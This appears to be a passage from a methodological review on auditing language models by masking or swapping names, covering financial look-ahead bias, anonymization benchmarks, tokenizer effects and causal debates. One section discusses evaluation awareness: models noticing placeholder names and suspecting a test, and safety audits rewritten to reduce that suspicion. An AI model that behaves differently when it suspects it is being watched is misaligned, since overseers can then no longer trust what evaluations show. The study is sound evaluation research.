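The masked transcripts still predicted both outcomes, but less well. When Wu and colleagues added the original tone score to the statistical model, the coefficient on the software-masked score fell from 2.331 to 0.775.

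This does not mean that masking removed two-thirds of the information. When two similar scores predict the same outcome, the statistical model divides the credit between them. Without other control variables, the masked score's coefficient would be

coefficient alongside the original = (m − r × o) / (1 − r²)

where o and m are the coefficients that the original and masked scores have on their own, and r is the correlation between the scores. With o = 2.487, m = 2.331 and r = 0.864, the formula gives 0.72, close to the reported 0.775. If masking had removed nothing useful and m were also 2.487, the coefficient would still be only about 1.33. The loss is easier to see from the scores on their own, where masking reduced the coefficient by about 6%.

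### Do the two results conflict?

The results on share returns conflict less than they seem to. Engelberg and colleagues could reasonably describe a 6% loss as similar predictive value, and a correlation of 0.864 is compatible with 90% agreement on tone. Their figures also exclude articles in which a model could still identify the company, which may be the articles that depend most on specific details.

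The type of text differs too. The earnings calls in the study by Wu and colleagues average about 9,500 tokens, while news articles are usually much shorter. When Wu and colleagues tested 52,716 headlines, the masked versions performed only slightly worse than the originals when used alone. The drop was largest for predicting downgrades, where the masked scores added nothing detectable to the original score. The abstract by Engelberg and colleagues reports no comparable test.

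The studies disagree more about what the remaining difference means. In simplified form,

original − masked = look-ahead advantage + useful information lost − distraction removed

Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. That is correct if masking removes at least as much useful information as distraction, but Glasserman and Lin's results suggest that distraction can have the larger effect. For example, if look-ahead bias added 5 points to a model's accuracy, useful information added 1 and distraction subtracted 4, masking would lower accuracy by only 2 points, which is less than the look-ahead bias.

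For text written after the model's training cutoff, the look-ahead term is zero. Wu and colleagues still found a loss from masking on such text, so the useful information that masking removed must have outweighed the distraction it removed. They also checked calls from the year before the cutoff, when the model could have remembered some outcomes. The original text predicted downgrades no better in that year than after the cutoff, even over a three-month horizon. The same check on share returns was uninformative because tone predicted returns less well before the cutoff, which look-ahead bias cannot explain.

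This is evidence against a large look-ahead bias in one task, but other tasks may differ. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for the bias using events that should have been impossible to predict from the information provided. They found it in predictions of companies' risk factors from earnings calls and of election winners from candidates' biographies.

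### Names, numbers and what the text already says

Wu and colleagues' software masked dates and financial figures as well as names, so the loss they measured did not come only from removing names. In the $10 million example, the software would hide the income as well as the firm.

Their results suggest that not knowing the company explains only part of the loss. GPT-4o-mini could name two-thirds of the companies after the software masking and fewer than a tenth after the repeated masking, but the two versions predicted returns and downgrades about equally well. If the loss came mainly from not knowing the company, the software-masked version should have done better.

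Wu and colleagues then restored one type of detail at a time. A one-standard-deviation increase in the downgrade score had raised the probability of a downgrade by 4.7 points with everything masked and 6.1 points with nothing masked. Restoring only the numbers, or only the names of people and organizations, increased the 4.7-point effect to 5.8 points. Restoring only places increased it to 4.9.

Numbers and names each recovered about 80% of the loss, so their contributions must overlap. Either may give the model enough context to interpret the rest of the call. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the standard error of the original 6.1-point estimate is about 1.1 points.

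Wu and colleagues had the model score ten credit-risk factors and support each score with a quotation. After software masked the transcripts, only 34% of the model's original reasons about a company's competitive position still relied on the same passage. The model also gave most factors a higher average risk score. Repeating the task on the original transcripts would show how much of these changes happens by chance.

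Researchers who leave the financial figures in place have generally found smaller effects. In the news test by Dehkordi and colleagues, which kept earnings, revenue and forecasts, the rank correlation between one model's predictions and the day's share movements was 0.026 with names masked and 0.029 with names visible. But this model identified the masked companies more often than the others did, so masking may not have removed much of the information available to it.

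Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, had a model score 41,640 analyst reports on ten questions, such as whether earnings would grow, and used the scores to tell whether the analyst had raised or lowered the share's target price. They hid the company, the target price, both or neither. In all four versions, the scores ranked a report with a raised target above one with a lowered target 86% of the time. A report explains whether the company's outlook is good or bad, so a model may not need the name to understand it.

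A name matters more when the prompt contains little other information about the company. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave trading agents past prices and trading data for large Chinese companies, but no news or accounts. With real stock codes, one model called company SH601857 a "defensive blue-chip" and bought more. With the same numbers under anonymous codes, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. The description must have come from the model's training, since the prompt didn't include what the company did.

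The model got a fact about the company from its name, but its returns are little evidence that the fact helped it trade. When it could use research tools, its median return was −2.11% with real codes and dates and −1.83% with both hidden.

Masking names can change the size of an estimate without changing the main conclusion. *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026) used news to estimate the risk that trouble at each of eight banks would pose to the financial system. Estimated risk rose during crises whether or not the names were visible, but the masked and unmasked estimates differed by roughly 12% to 14%.

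### Which benchmarks lose accuracy

In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five older models on 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to finance. They replaced names and other identifying details with numbered labels, using the same label for every mention of an entity. They put the original details back before scoring the answers. The table shows the scores of two models on seven of the benchmarks, where 1 is the maximum.

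| Benchmark | Replaced details per question | GPT-4o mini, before → after | Qwen2.5-72B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answering from supplied documents) | 79.5 | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 67.5 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 52.4 | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.23 → 0.19 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 12.7 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
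| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 7.4 | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 2.5 | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.8 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.95 → 0.91 |

The number of names does not explain the losses. RGB and MuSR have the most replaced details, but only RGB's scores collapsed. MMLU-Pro lost 8 to 10 points with far fewer replacements. Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between a benchmark's loss and its length or number of entities, although 11 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

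Whether removing names also removes needed information seems to depend on how the task uses them. MuSR includes murder mysteries with invented suspects, and the story supplies everything the model needs to know about them. "Person 1" works as well as a name, as long as it always refers to the same suspect. GPT-4o mini's score on MuSR fell to 0.58 when Deußer and colleagues used one label for a whole category of entities, and to 0.52 when they used the same marker for every detail.

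Other questions depend on what the name means. One asks what causes a solar eclipse. Masking replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels, so the model could no longer tell the right answer from a wrong one. In another, the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40, but with both amounts hidden, the model concluded that it had fallen. Missing information caused these errors, so they aren't evidence of bias towards a name.

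On TruthfulQA, four of the five models improved with names masked, Llama-3.1-8B by 8 points. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names can trigger false associations, much like the distraction effect in finance. But masking made some answers worse here too. When it hid "Europe" in a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, GPT-4o mini answered with a made-up placeholder.

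Some of the scores are also doubtful. In a published MedQA example, masking replaced three of the four answer options with product labels. The model leaned towards option A and the answer key listed C, but the software gave the model full marks.

Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models depend more on names. Their evidence is that masking names lowered Qwen2.5-72B's scores by 6.9 points on average, but those of the weakest model, Teuken-7B, by only 2.3. However, Teuken-7B scored almost zero on two benchmarks even before masking, so its scores there could hardly fall. Excluding the RGB benchmark also reduces Qwen's average loss to 3.2 points.

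### Separating a name effect from lost information

One solution is to put the useful facts back without the name. An evaluator can compare the named version with one that uses a placeholder and one that adds a functional description, such as "a profitable electronics company with annual sales of several hundred billion dollars". If the correct answers are known,

share restored = (accuracy with description − accuracy with placeholder) / (accuracy with name − accuracy with placeholder)

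In an invented example, a model judges 70% of texts correctly with names, 60% with placeholders and 68% with descriptions. The descriptions restore 8 of the 10 lost points, so the names mostly provided facts that the evaluator can supply in another way. The other two points may come from facts missing from the descriptions or from remembered outcomes. Using texts from after the model's training would rule out remembered outcomes. The evaluator should also check whether the model recognizes the company from the description, since that could restore accuracy too.

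If removing names changes the judgments but not their accuracy, lost information is a less likely explanation. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), a model chose the 20 most attractive shares from about 500 large American companies, using the same financial data with and without the stock codes. On average, seven of the 20 choices changed when the codes were visible. This shows that the codes affected the selection, but not whether they improved it. An evaluator could check by comparing the later returns of the shares that entered the list with those that left it.

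Masking one type of detail at a time helps to identify which type caused a loss of accuracy, but it can miss information that two types both provide. In the downgrade test, names and numbers each restored most of the lost accuracy. Removing only the names might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, because the numbers would still provide context, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the names carried no useful information. Testing all four combinations of visible and hidden names and numbers would reveal the overlap.

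Without known outcomes, the evaluator can still find the texts that masking changed most. Wu and colleagues calculate

gap = | masked score / ρ − original score |

where both scores are standardized and ρ is the correlation between them. In their downgrade test, a gap one standard deviation larger than average made the masked score 24% to 37% less predictive, depending on the masking method. A large gap is a reason to read both versions of a text, though it could also mean that masking removed a distraction.

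Another approach keeps the name and tries to suppress what the model remembers. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use a prompt that brings out the model's memory of past outcomes, then reduce the influence of that memory on its answer without retraining the model. This could also suppress useful knowledge, such as the size of the company. An evaluator could test for this on news from after the model's training, since the model can't remember those outcomes. If the method lowers accuracy on that news, it is probably removing useful information.

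## What can be concluded from a difference, or from no difference?

Removing a name can also remove useful information, so a changed judgment doesn't prove that the model was biased. An unchanged judgment is just as easy to misread, because a model can give the same answer with and without the name for reasons that have little to do with the stated facts.

### When the answer stays the same

The words in a description have their own associations too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2, an early language model, continue the sentence "The nurse said that". It gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, although the sentence names nobody. If an evaluator shortens "Maria Lopez, a nurse" to "a nurse" and the answer stays the same, a stereotype about nurses could be the reason. Similarly, the labels "global brand" and "local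 brand" influenced models' opinions of products.

Suppose a model rates a company's backup batteries 8 out of 10 both when the prompt includes the company's real name and when it includes only the description "a German engineering company". The data sheet gives a failure rate of 1%. The rating could depend on the failure rate or on the reputation of German engineering. Three more versions of the prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

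| Change to the text | Rating if the failure rate matters | Rating if the association with Germany matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the description | Stays at 8 | May fall if the new wording is less flattering |
| Raise the failure rate to 5% | Falls | Stays at 8 |
| Replace Germany with Portugal | Stays at 8 | Changes |

Rewording the country's name is the weakest of these tests, because "a manufacturer based in Munich" still suggests Germany. Rewording the fact itself is more useful. If the sheet lists 99% of the batteries as working instead of 1% as failed, a model that simply gives higher ratings to smaller numbers will lower its rating. If the rating depends on both the failure rate and the country, comparing how much it moves when each one changes shows which matters more.

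The model may also have recognized the company. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes inside organizations, used disguised records of real changes. In an early check, at least one model flagged the source of 37 of the 38 candidate changes. But a model can identify an organization without knowing how a change turned out, so the researchers added a second check in which they asked about the outcomes directly. An evaluator who finds that a model recognizes an entity should also test whether it knows the outcome before concluding that it recalled the answer.

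An answer can also stay the same for more ordinary reasons. The name and the facts may point to the same answer, as they did for Laya, the small decision model, before researchers swapped its option names. Or the scale may be too coarse to show a difference, as when whole-number ratings hid a preference for prestigious universities in peer review.

### When the answer changes

Sometimes the answer should change with the name. An and Rudinger (2023) point out in *Nichelle and Nancy* that the question "What year was Adam Smith born?" has a different answer when the name becomes Bessie Smith. Their experiment used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should make no difference. They tested whether models respond to the race and gender that a first name suggests or to the number of tokens in it. It is easy to confuse the two in an audit, because White and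 male names are more often a single token.

An and Rudinger sorted 686 names into groups with the same race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens. They then put particular words into wrong answers and measured how often BERT, a small and now very old model, chose those answers. With the name Nichelle, for example, BERT chose 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". Repeating this with hundreds of words gave each name a profile.

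If names made no difference, a simple classifier could not tell from a profile which of two groups its name belonged to, and would be right about half the time. It was right nearly every time for almost all pairs of groups. It could separate Black from White female names when all were single tokens, and Black female names with one token from those with three. Both the group and the number of tokens therefore affected the model. The classifier's accuracy shows that the differences were consistent, but they may have been small.

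The groups differed in frequency, so rarity may explain part of the token effect. However, the profiles clustered only weakly by frequency. The results were also weaker for two other models, which split names differently. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in the others.

Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies but still split some names into more tokens than others. Of the nearly half a million first names that Nayeem and Rafiei checked, only 4,052 were a single token in all 12 tokenizers. Frequency and length explain only part of the gap between racial groups. After adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token in at least one tokenizer were 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black people as for names associated with White people.

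Whether this affects a model's answers depends on the task. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (*Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked small open-weight models which of two first names best fitted a sentence, such as one about a 20th high school reunion. The models tended to choose the more popular name, but the number of tokens in a name had no visible effect. This doesn't contradict An and Rudinger's result. Bhetwal and colleagues drew their names from the 500 most popular for each gender in each decade, which probably left few names with many tokens. Their models also chose a name for a situation, while An and Rudinger had BERT answer questions about a named person.

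The largest effect in the newer study came from the order in which the names were listed. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second. An evaluator who always listed the male name first would have mistaken this for a strong preference for men.

A useful control is to change the name but not the racial group it suggests. If replacing Emily with Emilee moves a rating about as much as replacing Emily with Lakisha, the second shift is poor evidence of racial bias. The evaluator should count tokens with the tested model's tokenizer, since a name that is one token in one model can be several in another.

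Replacing a name can also damage the text. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, asked five small models how two people or things in a sentence were related. One sentence mentioned Niels Bohr and his son Aage. Software renamed only the father, producing "Devin Rodriguez and his son Aage".

In one version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 69.6% with the original names to 14.4% with software-generated ones, but only to 53.4% with the labels XXX and YYY. Lost familiarity with the real people can't explain why the generated names lowered the score so much more than the labels, which hide identity more completely. In another version, the labels raised Flan-T5 XL's score from 40.2% to 49.3%. Efeoglu and Paschke did not check whether the new names changed the sentences' meaning or made them less natural, and they say their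 results do not establish memorization.

Better replacement names reduce this problem. Tighidet and colleagues' instructions for inventing names rule out words that imply the opposite of an entity's role, as well as near-copies of historical labels such as "Frankish".

### Do placeholders make a model suspect a test?

A placeholder such as "Company A" might lead a model to treat the prompt as a test and answer more carefully than usual. No published study seems to have measured this for the names of people, companies or products. The nearest evidence is from the 2025 interim report *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, in which models rated transcripts of coding agents as less realistic when the transcripts contained generic file paths such as "foo/bar.py". This is a correlation, and the transcripts also differed in other ways.

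Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned either the format of the task or artificial-looking material, such as made-up websites and simplified variable names, compared with about 60% in the largest models they tested. These figures combine both kinds of reason, so they don't show how much names matter.

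Developers of safety tests assume that names matter. Under the scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a scenario scores lower if it has a chief executive called "John Smith" or a company called "Tech Company". Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes rewriting an automated auditing tool's scenarios, partly by adding specific and varied names and places. On Claude models, the rewritten scenarios reduced signs that the model suspected a test by a median of 21.7%. But the researchers also made several other changes, including making opportunities for bad behavior less obvious.

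Names may matter less than the scenario as a whole. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* found that harmful scenarios and unnatural conversations affected the realism of full audits more than the quality of individual prompts did. An ordinary product rating involves neither a harmful scenario nor an unnatural conversation.

An evaluator could measure the effect directly by running each item under a real name, an invented name and a placeholder, then scoring the model's written reasoning for suspicion. Betley and colleagues have a suitable scale, from 1 (no sign of suspicion) to 7. If suspicion rises only under the placeholder, the difference between the named and nameless answers may partly reflect how the model behaves when it suspects a test. Low scores would be less conclusive, since a model's suspicion may not appear in its written reasoning.

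### Is a name legitimate evidence?

Even a name effect that survives all these checks may be reasonable, because a brand's record can be evidence of quality. Statistics gives a rule for how much weight that record deserves. If the stated facts suggest a quality of x and products sold under the name have an average quality of m, the best estimate is

estimate = (1 − w)x + wm

w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ² measures the uncertainty in the stated facts, and τ² measures how much quality varies among products with that name. The formula assumes that this uncertainty and this variation both follow normal distributions. If two products have the same stated facts and the same σ² and τ², the justified gap between their ratings is w times the difference between their brands' averages.

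In an invented example, one brand's products have averaged 10 points more than another's in laboratory tests. If σ² and τ² are equal, w is 0.5 and the name justifies a 5-point gap in ratings. With four times as many independent measurements on each data sheet, σ² falls to a quarter, so w is 0.2 and the justified gap is 2 points. A model that still rates the products 5 points apart gives the name too much weight.

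Forced choices can't show whether a name effect is justified, because even a 2-point expected advantage is a reason to choose the better-known brand every time.

The opposing view is that some tasks rule out using the name, however informative it is. If the task is to judge only the text, using the name is an error even when it leads to a true answer, as it usually did when a model labeled celebrities' occupations from memory. Fairness can also rule out using accurate information. An employer who rejected an applicant because of the average record of people with similar names would be judging that person by what others had done, whereas Duracell's reputation comes from its own products.

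A change in judgment when the name is removed does not always show an error. A university's name is evidence of what an applicant studied, but it may also reflect family income. A new company has no record, and it may never get one if every buyer's assistant prefers companies that already have one. The evaluator therefore needs to decide before the test what information the judge may use. If the name is excluded, any effect it has is an error. If it is allowed, the evaluator has to estimate how large an effect would be justified, which requires evidence about the entities themselves.

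### A name as a bundle of traits

Another objection is to the claim, common in hiring audits, that a name swap changes an applicant's race and nothing else. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) argue that race is a collection of elements, such as skin color, dialect and neighborhood, and not a single property that an experimenter can switch. They still think causal claims are possible, and one of the two designs they recommend measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, such as a name on a resume. Greiner and Rubin (2011) had made a related proposal in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, to study how people respond to a perceived trait instead of the trait itself.

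Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, doubts that resume audits isolate race. If a racial cue changes how a reader interprets everything else about an applicant, two resumes that differ only in name do not describe otherwise identical people. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, but argues that they do so because people widely agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment.

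*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) develops the objection. It cites studies in which names associated with Black people led others to make assumptions about social status and criminal records. Suppose an evaluator adds "no criminal record" to every resume and the gap between two groups of names shrinks. The evaluator may have removed a separate influence or part of how race affects the judgment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers can't choose between these descriptions without saying what they think race is and what fair treatment requires, and that researchers rarely say either.

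Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that a test can change a signal without changing the thing it signals. A researcher can label the same painting as a forgery or an original and compare what buyers offer, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. Likewise, an audit replaces the applicant's name with one they would plausibly have had as a member of another group. The audit measures the response to the signal, regardless of what race is.

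The reply works best when the experimenter can change one signal without changing others. Weinberger contrasts resumes with a staged version of the 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, in which actors of the opposite gender copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many people in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the real one, partly because he smiled so much. Since people may judge a smiling man and a smiling woman differently, it is unclear whether the actor should have smiled less. The comparison becomes less clear as the experimenter has to adjust more signals. Weinberger also concedes that the method can't separate race from class.

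A text prompt is closer to the resume than to the debate, because the model has only the text to go on. An evaluator can also give the same model both versions of a prompt, as Vig and colleagues note about text changes in general, whereas an employer can't read the same application for the first time under two different names.

The measured effect therefore still stands, but the objection limits how an evaluator should describe it. A well-run swap is enough to show that a model gave lower scores under certain names. To attribute the gap to race, the evaluator needs many names, matched on frequency and tokens, and must account for what else those names suggest. Calling the gap discrimination also requires a view of what the model should have done.

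### What measurements inside the model can add

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for the influence of a name there. The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as gender from those numbers. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Singh and Chaudhary make this point about probes that detect whether a model has identified its input as a possible test.

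Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man" in their sentence, the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1. They then restored "nurse" but set one internal component to the value it would have had with "man". Any change in the ratio must have come through that component, and they call this change the indirect effect. They measured the direct effect by changing the word while holding the component at its original value. In GPT-2, much of the effect ran through relatively few components.

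Interventions on a model's internal activations can help explain a behavioral result. Karvonen and Marks, for example, reduced hiring gaps by editing the directions that track race and gender. Such interventions are especially useful when removing a name doesn't change the answer, because the model may have ignored the name, or two of the name's effects may have cancelled out. Blocking one pathway at a time could distinguish these cases.

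An intervention may produce a larger effect than anything that happens in normal use. When Nayeem and Rafiei pushed the internal representations of paired names in opposite directions, later choices moved as expected in at least 195 of 200 pairs in each of three models. This doesn't show that ordinary differences between names are large enough to change a decision.

The layer at which a difference is measured also matters. The differences in competence and medical concern between single-token and split names partway through the models had reversed by the output, so an evaluator who relied on the earlier measurement would have predicted the wrong direction.

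Internal measurements also can't show whether using a name was justified, because a deserved reputation and an unfair stereotype could affect the answer through the same components. Most of this work uses small open-weight models, so evaluators of commercial models usually have to rely on tests like those in the table.

### Result patterns and the tests that would decide

| Result | Possible readings | Deciding test |
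|---|---|---|
| Same answer with and without the name | The facts decided it, the model recognized the entity, or the description has the same associations | Change a relevant fact, then an irrelevant one; check recognition and recall separately |
| Same answer after a relevant fact changes | The model relied on a stereotype, or the change was too small | Make a larger change; replace the category word and keep the facts |
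| Different answers for two names from the same group | Frequency, token length, knowledge of a specific person, or chance | Repeat the same prompt; match names on frequency and tokens |
| Different answers for two groups of matched names | Response to race or gender, or to class and other traits the names suggest | Use names that vary in class within each group; state the other traits |
| Placeholder differs from both real and invented names | Reaction to the label, or suspicion of a test | Try several labels; score the reasoning for suspicion |
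| Accuracy falls without the name | Lost information, lost memory of the answer, or damaged text | Restore the facts without the name; use events from after training; have people check the text |
| Name effect shrinks as facts are added | The name stood in for missing evidence | Compare the remaining effect with the justified gap |
| Name effect stays the same as facts are added | The model gives the name too much weight, or the added facts don't address what the name suggests | Add direct evidence about what the name suggests |
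| A probe finds the group but answers stay the same | The model did not use the information, or its effects cancelled out | Block the internal pathways one at a time |
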